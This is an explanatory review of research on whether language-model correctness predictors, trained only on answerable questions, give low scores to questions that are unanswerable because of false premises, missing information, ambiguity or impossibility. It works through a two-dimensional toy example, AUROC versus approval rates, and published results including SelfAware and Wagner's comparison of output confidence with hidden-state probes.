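# Do correctness predictors trained on answerable questions catch questions that have no answer?

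## What a correctness predictor learns, and what its training leaves out

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. A correctness predictor is trained to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right, given the question and sometimes the answer as well. Developers use these estimates to decide when a model should decline to answer, when it should search for documents first, and which of several models should take a question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used them to divide mathematics problems among a pool of models and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

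Developers usually train these predictors on questions that have answers, but people also ask questions that don't, such as those that assume something false. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false assumptions in about a quarter of the questions collected from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found them in about 13% of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, though a sample that small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 8 to 21%.

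A correctness predictor might give a question with no correct answer a low score, as it would any question the model is going to get wrong, or it might approve it. The outcome depends on whether the model's internal activity shows the same pattern when the model lacks the answer as when no answer exists. Most of the experiments on this use open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

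### How the scores work

As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector called a hidden state, often several thousand numbers long, for each position in the text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on hidden states to predict some property of the text or of what the model will do next.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give about the simplest recipe for a probe that predicts correctness. They feed the model a question and save the hidden state at the last token, before the model has written anything. Then they let it answer and compare the answer with the reference. After thousands of questions they average the hidden states that preceded right answers, μ_true, and those that preceded wrong ones, μ_false. The difference w = μ_true − μ_false is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question with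 hidden state h gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far the question lies towards the "right" side.

In six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction fitted to trivia questions ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 73 to 83% of the time on new trivia. The figure was 73 to 88% on questions about which country a city is in, but 50 to 60% on grade-school math word problems, little better than chance. A correctness predictor can therefore fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions that do have answers, so if it does poorly on unanswerable questions, the lack of an answer may not be the cause.

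Two older scores come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", scores a question before anyone has proposed an answer. The group trained an extra output on the model to produce it. Their 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho hall was placed before the question. P(True) scores a particular proposed answer. The experimenter shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability the model puts on "true".

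Output confidence needs no such prompt. It is a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them. For example, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens together with the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spread probability across the possible first tokens.

P(IK) and question-only probes predict correctness before the model answers, while P(True) and output confidence evaluate an answer it has already given.

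### Where the labels come from

To train any of these predictors, a developer asks the model a question, grades what it writes, and fits the score to the grade. Lugoloobi and colleagues write the target down exactly. For a model π and a question q with reference answer y*, the expected success rate is

s(π, q) = E[ 1(a = y*) ],

where a is an answer drawn at random from the model, and 1(…) equals one when the answer matches and zero when it does not. They estimate it from 50 attempts per question for their smaller models and 5 for the largest. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30. For programming tasks a set of unit tests can stand in for y*, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), where the label is simply whether the model's first attempt passed.

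A label of this kind records only whether the model succeeded. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example they owe to the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four, and its success rate will make it look knowledgeable. The predictor can also rely on surface cues, which are features of a question's wording or topic that correlate with the label and can be used without drawing on the model's knowledge. In the programming study, prompt length alone ranked passes above failures 66% of the time, against 88% for the probe. The probe clearly adds something, but a fair share of its apparent foresight could be obtained by counting tokens.

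A question with no answer has no y*, so its success rate is undefined, not zero. It cannot enter the training set unless somebody invents a rule for it, and the usual datasets leave such questions out. Yu and colleagues point out that most question-answering datasets assume every question has a well-defined answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list questions with ambiguous or nuanced answers among the limits of their method, because a single true-or-false label cannot capture them.

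The consequence is easiest to see as a product. Someone deciding whether to trust a model wants

P(good answer) = P(an answer exists) × P(the model gets it right, if an answer exists).

Every question in the training set has an answer, so the factor P(an answer exists) always equals one, and the fitting procedure does not estimate it. The predictor learns the other factor and, at best, picks up this one by luck. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of how models decline to answer, defines one function a(x) for how far the question x can be answered and a separate function c(x, y) for confidence in the answer y. In its definition, a system declines outright if either is zero.

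A developer could address the gap by adding unanswerable questions to the training set with the label "wrong". The label would then cover both answerable questions the model got wrong and questions that have no answer. Whether a single score can detect both depends on how the model represents them.

### Five ways to have no answer

A question is unanswerable if it has no determinate correct answer, whatever the reason. A question that has an answer the model gets wrong does not count. The reason a question is unanswerable, called its ground of unanswerability, also determines what a good reply would be.

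The answers to some questions are unknowable. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of what Napoleon was eating when he decided to get married. Presumably there was an answer, but no record of it survives, so a good reply is that nobody knows.

Other questions lack information that the person asking could supply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Adding the weight would make this question answerable, whereas more detail about Napoleon's wedding plans would not make the question about his menu answerable.

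A false-premise question assumes something untrue. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) uses "How many eyes does the sun have?" as its standard example. The paper distinguishes this from "Does the sun have eyes?", an ordinary question that asks whether the sun has eyes instead of assuming it does, and whose answer is no. A good reply to a false-premise question corrects the assumption.

An ambiguous question has several readings that lead to different answers, with no sign of which one the asker meant. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could be about women's football (Spain), men's rugby (South Africa) or men's cricket (Australia). *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) draws on a set of 575 ambiguous questions. Each question has an average of 4.3 rewrites that are more specific, each with its own answer. A question can also have several right answers without being ambiguous. For example, a request to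 name one of the two sides in the English Civil War is clear, and either side is a correct answer.

Finally, formally impossible questions break a rule of mathematics or of a programming language. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses cot(−540°), which requires division by zero, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which fails because integers have no `startswith` method. Models in the paper's experiments answered 0 to the first and True to the second.

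Some questions fit more than one of these groups. Amayuelas and colleagues classify "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" as incomplete, though it could also be treated as falsely assuming a single weight. Kirichenko and colleagues use six groups, including matters of opinion and questions whose answer has changed since the model's training, and say that their groups overlap. Du and Hu argue that experiments should keep formal impossibility, missing evidence and false premises separate, since researchers establish the ground truth and build the comparison questions differently for each. That seems right methodologically, but it leaves open whether the model itself distinguishes between them.

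### Two meanings of "answerable"

"Answerable" has two meanings in the literature that are easy to confuse. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, call a question answerable if the model being tested gets it right when it picks the most probable token at every step. A question with a well-known answer is therefore "non-answerable" if the model gets it wrong. Wagner calls a question answerable if it has a determinate answer, whether or not the model can give it.

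Chen and colleagues report that their score separates "answerable" from "non-answerable" trivia questions with an accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, for a model of 3.8 billion parameters. Here, "answerable" questions are those the model gets right, and "non-answerable" questions are those it gets wrong. The study uses only questions with definite answers, so the figure doesn't measure how well the score detects false premises or missing information.

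From here on, "answerable" has the meaning Wagner gives it. Correct items are answerable questions that the model answers correctly, wrong items are answerable questions that it answers wrongly, and unanswerable items are questions that have no answer. An answerability detector is a classifier trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

### When a high score is deserved

A predictor can be right to give a high score to a question classed as unanswerable. Asked how many eyes the sun has, a model may reply that the sun has none, which seems a perfectly good answer. Yu and colleagues argue on these grounds that false-premise questions, which earlier classifications list as unanswerable, can be answered by correcting the premise. If P(IK) is high because the model is about to give that correction, the score is right.

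Papers differ in how they grade such replies. *FreshLLMs* (2023) gives credit on a false-premise question only if the response points out the false premise, so "I don't know" gets no credit. Kirichenko and colleagues count both "I don't know" and a correction such as "the sun has no eyes" as abstaining, which is the behaviour they want. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose questions all have answers, mark "I don't know" as incorrect.

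For ambiguous questions, a lenient grader with a list of possible readings could accept an answer that fits any one of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) instead counts a request for clarification as correct and any definite answer as wrong, even if it matches what the asker meant.

Wang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. A reply to a false-premise question gets 1 if it ignores or reinforces the false assumption and 5 if it clearly identifies the assumption and explains the error. For sound questions they reverse the scale, so a reply gets 1 if it "corrects" something true. Scoring sound questions is necessary because a model that disputes everything would score well on false-premise questions alone.

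A wrongful approval occurs when a question's score clears the threshold for answering and the model then answers without pointing out the problem with the question. The scores alone give an upper limit on wrongful approvals, since the model may still correct some of the questions that clear the threshold. The gap between that limit and the actual number depends on the model and the prompt, and it can be very small. When Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 120 false-premise questions from the *CREPE* collection with an ordinary request for an answer, a detector that looked for explicit objections found none.

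### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy example shows how a predictor can be excellent on answerable questions and still useless on unanswerable ones. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, x and y. Correct items are centered on (1, 0) and wrong items on (−1, 0). The two groups are equal in size, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one in every direction.

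The best possible predictor compares how probable each group makes a given point. The log-odds that an item is correct are

−½[(x − 1)² + y²] + ½[(x + 1)² + y²] = 2x.

The y terms cancel because both groups have the same spread of y, so y carries no information about correctness and the ideal predictor does not use it. The difference-of-means method gives the same result, since the line from one average to the other runs along the x axis. This predictor predicts correctness well, ranking a random correct item above a random wrong one 92% of the time.

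We now add unanswerable items, which were not used in training, and centre them well below the other groups at y = −3. The predictor converts log-odds of 2x into a probability, so its predictions for the new items depend only on their x positions. The table assumes that these items scatter around their centre as the other groups do.

| Centre of the unanswerable items | Score at the centre | Share scoring above 0.5 | Chance that a correct item outranks an unanswerable one |
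|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | 0.12 | 16% | 0.92 |
| (0, −3) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.76 |
| (1, −3) | 0.88 | 84% | 0.50 |

The predictor rejects unanswerable items as readily as wrong ones in the top row, but approves them as readily as correct ones in the bottom row. An experimenter who saw only the top row might conclude that the predictor had learned to recognise unanswerable items. A detector that uses only y, with a cut at −1.5, catches about 93% of the items in each of the three groups and falsely rejects about 7% of answerable questions.

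The wrong items might sit slightly lower, around (−1, −0.5), if questions the model gets wrong have a little in common with questions nobody can answer. The ideal log-odds would then be 2x + 0.5y + 0.125, and the scores at the three centres would fall to 0.03, 0.20 and 0.65. Training on answerable questions alone would thus make the predictor somewhat sensitive to unanswerable ones, though it would still score the last group as more likely right than wrong.

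The example lets us state three hypotheses precisely enough to test, but it is not evidence about real models. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and a probe fitted to a finite set of questions will put some weight on directions unrelated to correctness, so its scores on unfamiliar questions may partly reflect chance features of the training sample.

The shared-signal hypothesis holds that a model has one internal marker for "no good answer is coming", which groups unanswerable questions with those it gets wrong. A correctness predictor would then reject questions without answers even though its training included none. A finding by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues mildly supports this. Some of their models wrote "I don't know" to certain questions although the prompt pressed for an answer, and those questions scored even lower on the correctness direction than the ones the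 models attempted and missed. The direction seems to register something like confidence. But every one of those questions had an answer, so the finding covers only cases where the model lacks knowledge and doesn't test questions that have no answer.

The table illustrates the two-signal hypothesis, under which answerability has its own direction and a correctness predictor may give unanswerable questions any score. If the hypothesis is right, an answerability detector should group answerable questions the model gets wrong with those it gets right. A detector trained on questions that are unanswerable for one reason should also work on those that are unanswerable for other reasons.

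Alternatively, each ground may have its own signal. False premises might displace a hidden state along y, ambiguity along a third coordinate z, and impossible arithmetic along a fourth. A detector trained on false premises would then miss ambiguous questions, and a developer would need a separate detector for each ground, including grounds nobody had thought of. The directions could also partly overlap, as in the tilted version of the example.

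We can't decide between these from a detector's success alone. If the unanswerable questions in a dataset come from philosophy and the answerable ones from quiz shows, a classifier can separate them by topic, and high accuracy would be weak evidence of what the model represents. The informative experiments either hold the wording and topic fixed or test a detector on a kind of question absent from its training.

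### Ranking well and still approving everything

Most of the experiments measure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ranking percentages given earlier are AUROCs.

The AUROC depends on which classes are compared. In the top row of the table, it is 0.92 when unanswerable items are compared with correct ones, 0.50 with wrong ones, and 0.71 with all answerable items together. A single AUROC for "detecting unanswerable questions" therefore means little unless the comparison class is stated.

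AUROC also ignores the values of the scores. Kadavath and colleagues note that it does not measure calibration, meaning whether questions scored 0.8 are answered correctly 80% of the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use it because it requires no threshold, but a system in use needs one to decide whether to answer. The approval rate is the share of unanswerable questions whose score clears the threshold for answering.

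A predictor can do well on AUROC and badly on approval rate, or the reverse. If it gives every correct item 0.9 and every false-premise item 0.8, its AUROC is 1.0 because every correct item outranks every false-premise item, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 approves all the false-premise questions. A predictor that gives everything 0.3 has an AUROC of 0.5, and at the same threshold it approves no unanswerable questions. It approves no answerable ones either, so the approval rate for unanswerable questions has to be read alongside the rate for correct items.

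Because the ranking is perfect, moving the threshold to 0.85 would fix the problem. But developers usually have only answerable questions to tune with, so they can't tell that the threshold needs to be that high. If correct items score 0.9 and wrong items 0.2, every threshold between those values works perfectly on the tuning set, including both 0.5 and 0.85.

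## Trained predictors tried on questions without answers

The best-known early study of correctness predictors didn't test them on unanswerable questions. A later study did, and its predictor gave those questions low scores, but the study's own control experiments leave the reason uncertain.

### P(IK) and the supply of an answer

Kadavath and colleagues built their training set for P(IK) from trivia questions. If the model answered a question correctly in 20 of its 30 attempts, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, along with the new output, to predict these labels from the last token of the question.

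The training questions came without articles, yet P(IK) for the rodeo question rose sharply when an article containing the answer preceded it. Across trivia questions, a relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text. For grade-school math problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct worked solution, and fell when the solution was to a different problem. A flawed solution that led to a wrong answer produced a lower P(IK) than a correct one, but still higher than was warranted.

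P(IK) therefore depends on more than the wording of the question. It rises when the model becomes able to find an answer, which is a reason to hope that it stays low when no answer exists. But the rodeo question had an answer all along, and the article only changed whether the model could find it. A false-premise question also gives the model a misleading statement, which might raise the score as the flawed solutions did.

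Kadavath and colleagues tested neither P(IK) nor P(True) on unanswerable questions. In their closest experiment, they replaced the last option in multiple-choice tests with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. The experiment measured the model's choices rather than P(IK), and the questions still had a right answer. But it suggests that models of that generation were poor at detecting when every concrete answer offered was wrong.

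Their tests on unfamiliar tasks are also relevant, since unanswerable questions would be unfamiliar to a predictor trained on trivia. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the 52-billion-parameter model. The version in the right-hand column was trained on the first four tasks in the table, so the math word problems were new to both versions.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
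|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Filling in the missing word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Grade-school math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-only version gave uniformly low scores on the missing-word task, even to passages the model could complete. An experimenter who saw only low scores on a new kind of question could easily conclude, wrongly, that the predictor could identify questions the model can't answer. On the math problems, the trivia-only version was mostly underconfident, and the version trained on four tasks was overconfident. Whether a predictor gives low or high scores to an unfamiliar kind of question can thus depend on which tasks it was trained on.

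### What "I don't know" replies show

The question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave its lowest scores to questions that the models answered with "I don't know", which suggested that ignorance and unanswerability share a signal. Part of this result follows from the method, because the group counted those replies as wrong when computing the direction used to score the questions.

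The most extreme scores also fit a simpler reading, that the direction tracks how famous a person is. When the group asked Mistral 7B for the birth years of notable people, the highest-scoring right answers were those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth the model put ten years too late. The answer for the British actor Jim Carter was among the lowest-scoring right ones. The group interprets the direction as confidence, which is compatible with the fame reading, since a model has good reason to be more confident about famous people. But the two readings lead to different predictions for a question such as "In which year did Charles Darwin win the Nobel Prize?", which names a famous person but has no answer.

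A model can also say "I don't know" for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, some about events after its training data ended and others about obscure older facts. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong but never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all the questions about recent events named a year. Kazei concludes that the date, not any uncertainty inside the model, triggered the refusals.

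Kazei then altered the hidden state directly. Pushing it along a direction associated with refusal made most of the replies that had been wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these became complete refusals. Pushing it the opposite way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left the correct answers intact. In this model, at least, the direction seems to control how a reply begins, not the knowledge stored in the model. A link between low correctness scores and "I don't know" replies is therefore weak evidence that the model detects when a question has no answer.

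### The test on SelfAware

A more direct test is to train a predictor on right and wrong answers and then try it on questions that have no answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this with the model's own statements of confidence. They asked the model each training question once, then fine-tuned it to add "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. They then tested whether it refused 1,032 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware collection, 2,365 false-premise questions and 2,078 questions about invented concepts. The number of refusals alone can't show whether the model recognizes that a question has no answer, because a model that has learned to say "I am unsure" about anything unfamiliar will also refuse many of these questions.

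Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested predictors that estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct, given the question and the answer. They drew about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, including science exams, yes-or-no questions and math problems, and graded the answers of six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

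They compared three ways of training. The simplest was a probe, here a small neural network that read the model's last layer while the model stayed frozen. The second added LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices inserted into the model, so that training could also change the hidden states the predictor read. In the third, they also used LoRA, but asked the model whether the answer was correct and trained it to choose between "no" and "yes". This last version did best on open-ended exam questions, where the probe on the frozen model lagged behind. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and worked almost as well as training on the full 20,000.

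The group then tested the LoRA-with-prompt predictor on the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware, and compared it with untrained P(True). The trained predictor gave the unanswerable questions lower confidence than P(True) did, and its probabilities for the answerable questions were well calibrated. The paper shows this only in a plot of the scores and doesn't report the size of the difference, an AUROC or an approval rate.

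This is the most direct evidence for a shared signal among these early studies, because no training question was labelled unanswerable. But the paper compares two predictors on the same questions, and one may assign lower confidence to all questions. Suppose untrained P(True) averaged 0.7 on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and the trained predictor averaged 0.4 on both. The trained predictor would then assign lower confidence to unanswerable questions than untrained P(True) does, as the paper reports, without distinguishing them from answerable ones.

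The plot separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but it doesn't divide the answerable ones by whether the model got them right. Comparing the unanswerable questions with those the model got right and those it got wrong, all scored by the same predictor, would be more informative. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in wording and subject, so surface cues could produce part of any gap between them.

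### Checking answers or recognising topics

Kapoor and colleagues considered two explanations for why their predictors worked. The predictors might detect whether the answer fits the question, or they might have learned which topics usually go with errors. The paper compared the second to someone who speaks only English and has a friend who dabbles in many languages. With a record of how often the friend makes mistakes in each language, the English speaker can estimate the chance of an error just by recognising which one the friend is speaking.

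To test whether the LoRA-with-prompt predictor relied on checking answers, the researchers trained another one after replacing each of the model's answers with an incorrect one. They kept the labels for the original answers, so checking the new answers couldn't help predict the labels. The predictor could learn only which kinds of questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as the frozen probe trained on real answers, but significantly worse than the LoRA-with-prompt predictor trained on real answers.

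They also replaced the model's hidden states with sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate, general-purpose program computes from text. A classifier trained on these performed about as well as the frozen probe. In another test, Mistral 7B learned to predict the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B learned to predict its own. These results suggest that a frozen probe may do little more than recognise topics on which the model tends to make mistakes. The predictor used on SelfAware had also learned something about whether answers fit their questions.

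Either kind of learning could lower the score of an unanswerable question. A predictor that recognises topics might give a low score to a question about the meaning of life because it resembles difficult questions from its training set, but it would then give a high score to an unanswerable question on an easy topic. A predictor that checks answers, which is closer to what a developer wants, might give a low score because a confident reply about the meaning of life doesn't fit the question. We can't tell from the SelfAware result how much each contributed, because the group ran the altered-data and embedding controls on ordinary exam questions, not on SelfAware.

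### How much of the signal is in the question

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) measured more closely what correctness probes gain from a model's internal state. They used a model's hidden states to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and separately made the same prediction from the hidden states of other models reading the same question. If a model has private information about its own knowledge, its own hidden states should predict its success better than those of other models.

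On complete test sets, predicting a model's correctness from its own states had no consistent advantage over using an outside source. On trivia, the model's own states scored 0.018 AUROC higher than the best outside source for Gemma-2-9B, the same for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.010 lower for Qwen-2.5-7B. According to the paper, this comparison can hide information found only in the model's own states. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so evidence that one will answer correctly also predicts success for the other.

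The group therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here the models' own states had an advantage on factual questions, of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for the same three models on trivia, but still none on math problems. The factual advantage was absent in the earliest layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from the model retrieving facts from memory. Even with this advantage, prediction hardly worked, as the published differences imply that the own-state probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these trivia questions.

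Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar pattern with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on questions that only the second could answer. The second model's average was 0.477 on questions that only it could answer and 0.409 on questions that only the first could. Each model's score depended on what that model knew, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

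Ashuach and colleagues also removed the grammar from the questions and left only the names and nouns, which accounted for a substantial part of the probes' success on factual questions. If familiar nouns raise the score, an unanswerable question like "How many eyes does the sun have?" should score high, because "eyes" and "sun" are common nouns. A question about an obscure medieval abbot should score low whether or not it has an answer.

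Kazei compared probes with classifiers that had no access to the hidden state and instead used the question's words, features such as its length, its subject area, and a label for its expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved the accuracy of correctness predictions by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, it added 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions, and the probe kept most of its signal when trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

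Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen gained hardly more than the smaller one. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such step. If that training is the cause, results on unanswerable questions may also vary from one model family to another, even when the models are similar in size.

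Predictors that also use the answer have a similar problem. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers.

 

The same paper found that crude automatic grading can create a false signal in the hidden states, and that the signal persists when the probe is applied to new data.

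*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which option a model's multiple-choice answer would end on, then tested it on pairs of answers to the same question that had ended on different options. The probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. It had apparently learned which option the question made likely, but little about which option a particular attempt would end on.

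Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues supply the best evidence on the other side. They compared their probe with classifiers trained on embeddings of the question text. On new trivia questions, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. On questions about which country a city is in, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.71, below the probe's for every model. The probe therefore picks up some signal that is missing from the text embedding and carries over to new subjects. A predictor trained on trivia would catch unanswerable questions only if that signal responded to them.

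### Scores on unfamiliar kinds of question

Even among questions with answers, often only a small part of what a predictor learns transfers to other question sets. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained on Gemma-3-4B to predict errors before the model answered. When a probe was moved from one set of medical questions to another, the average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558. Between sets of reading-comprehension questions it fell from 0.759 to 0.709, and between medicine and reading comprehension it was near 0.5 in both directions.

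The probes did poorly partly because they had too many coordinates to fit. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on several medical datasets at once and tested them on one they had left out. The AUROC was 0.627 with all 2,560 coordinates of the hidden state and averaged 0.677 with 250 coordinates picked at random. A probe with more coordinates evidently fits more of the incidental patterns in its training questions.

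A threshold may not transfer to new questions even when the ranking does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on trivia questions, and for Ministral 8B it ranked city questions well (AUROC 0.840). But when they also took the threshold from trivia, the classifier's accuracy on city questions was only 0.50, compared with 0.77 when both the direction and the threshold came from city questions.

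Kapoor and colleagues ran a test that comes close to the case of questions without answers. They asked LLaMA-2 7B to solve 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task absent from the predictor's training set, and only 3.2% of its programs passed the tests. The trained predictor ranked the programs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, though that figure depends on only about two passing programs. Its average calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual success rates, was 46 percentage points, although it had been well calibrated on the answerable questions in SelfAware. With so few correct programs, an error that large means its average score was between about 43% and 50%.

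## Correct, wrong and unanswerable questions scored side by side

Kapoor and colleagues plotted their predictor's scores on SelfAware for two groups of questions, answerable and unanswerable. Wagner also split the answerable questions by whether the model got them right, and scored all three groups the same way. With three groups, we can check whether unanswerable questions score like those the model gets right, like those it gets wrong, or like neither.

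### What is in SelfAware

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three independent annotators all judged unanswerable. They then sorted 100 of these by hand according to why they had no answer. Matters of taste, such as whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea, made up 27%. Another 25% were open scientific questions, 23% were philosophical, and 15% asked about imagined futures, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. The remaining 10% were math problems with an undetermined quantity. There is no category for false premises, so results on SelfAware mostly concern questions that are unknowable or a matter of opinion.

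The 2,337 answerable questions come from three question-answering datasets. Yin and colleagues used a text-similarity program to pick the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions. Nearly two-thirds come from SQuAD, for which people wrote questions about a Wikipedia passage they were shown. SelfAware leaves the passages out, so a few of its "answerable" questions may be unclear without them. People can't always tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart either. Two volunteers who judged 100 of the questions averaged about 85% on F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms.

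### Four readouts

Wagner tested five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. He asked each model 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for Qwen2.5-3B) and told it to answer in a few words. Wagner recorded the output confidence of each reply and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and graded replies to the answerable questions by matching them against a list of accepted answers.

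The models answered between 28% (Gemma) and 42% (Llama) of the answerable questions correctly. With so few correct answers (only 42 for Gemma, split between training and testing), the figures for predicting correctness are much less certain than those for answerability.

Wagner trained the same type of linear classifier on output confidence and on the hidden state, so that a trained probe would not be compared with a raw number. For each input, a correctness classifier learned to separate correct from wrong items, and an answerability classifier learned to separate answerable from unanswerable ones. The table gives the AUROCs of all four classifiers on held-out questions.

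| Source and target | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence predicted correctness fairly well in four of the five models but predicted answerability poorly in all five. The hidden state predicted answerability almost perfectly. It also predicted correctness well in the three larger models, so information about correctness isn't limited to output confidence.

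Some of these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for predicting correctness from Qwen2.5-3B's hidden state runs from 0.42 to 0.75, which includes chance performance. For Gemma, the layer Wagner's procedure selected scored 0.64, but two deeper layers scored 0.72 and 0.74, so Gemma's hidden state may hold more information about correctness than the table suggests. Wagner ran the 14-billion-parameter model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have distorted its output confidence, so that model's score of 0.64 is weak evidence that confidence gets less useful as models grow.

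### The L shape

The average scores of the three groups show more than the AUROCs do. Wagner standardized each score, so that zero is roughly the average over all questions and one unit is one standard deviation. For Gemma the averages were:

| Group | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

On a plot of answerability (vertical) against confidence (horizontal), correct items are at the top right, wrong items at the top left, and unanswerable items at the bottom left. Correct and wrong items differ by a full unit in confidence but have almost the same answerability score. The reverse is true of wrong and unanswerable items.

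The other four models show the same pattern. The difference in confidence between wrong and unanswerable items was at most 0.35 times the difference between correct and wrong items. For the answerability score, the difference between correct and wrong items was at most 0.07 times the difference between wrong and unanswerable items.

This matches the two-signal hypothesis, under which an answerability detector should group wrong items with correct ones. But output confidence behaves much as in the top row of the earlier two-dimensional example. It has no separate category for unanswerable questions, but it ranks them about as low as the wrong ones, so a system that uses it would still decline to answer many of them.

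Suppose, as an illustration, that Gemma's confidence scores are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of one. A developer who has only answerable questions to tune with might set the threshold at 0.27, halfway between the averages for correct and wrong items. About 69% of correct items would then pass, along with 31% of wrong items and 37% of unanswerable ones. In Wagner's Gemma sample, the system would answer about 29 correct, 33 wrong and 56 unanswerable questions, so only a quarter of its answers would be right. That share would be higher in ordinary use, because half the sample is unanswerable by design. The figures are also approximate, since real confidence scores aren't exactly normal.

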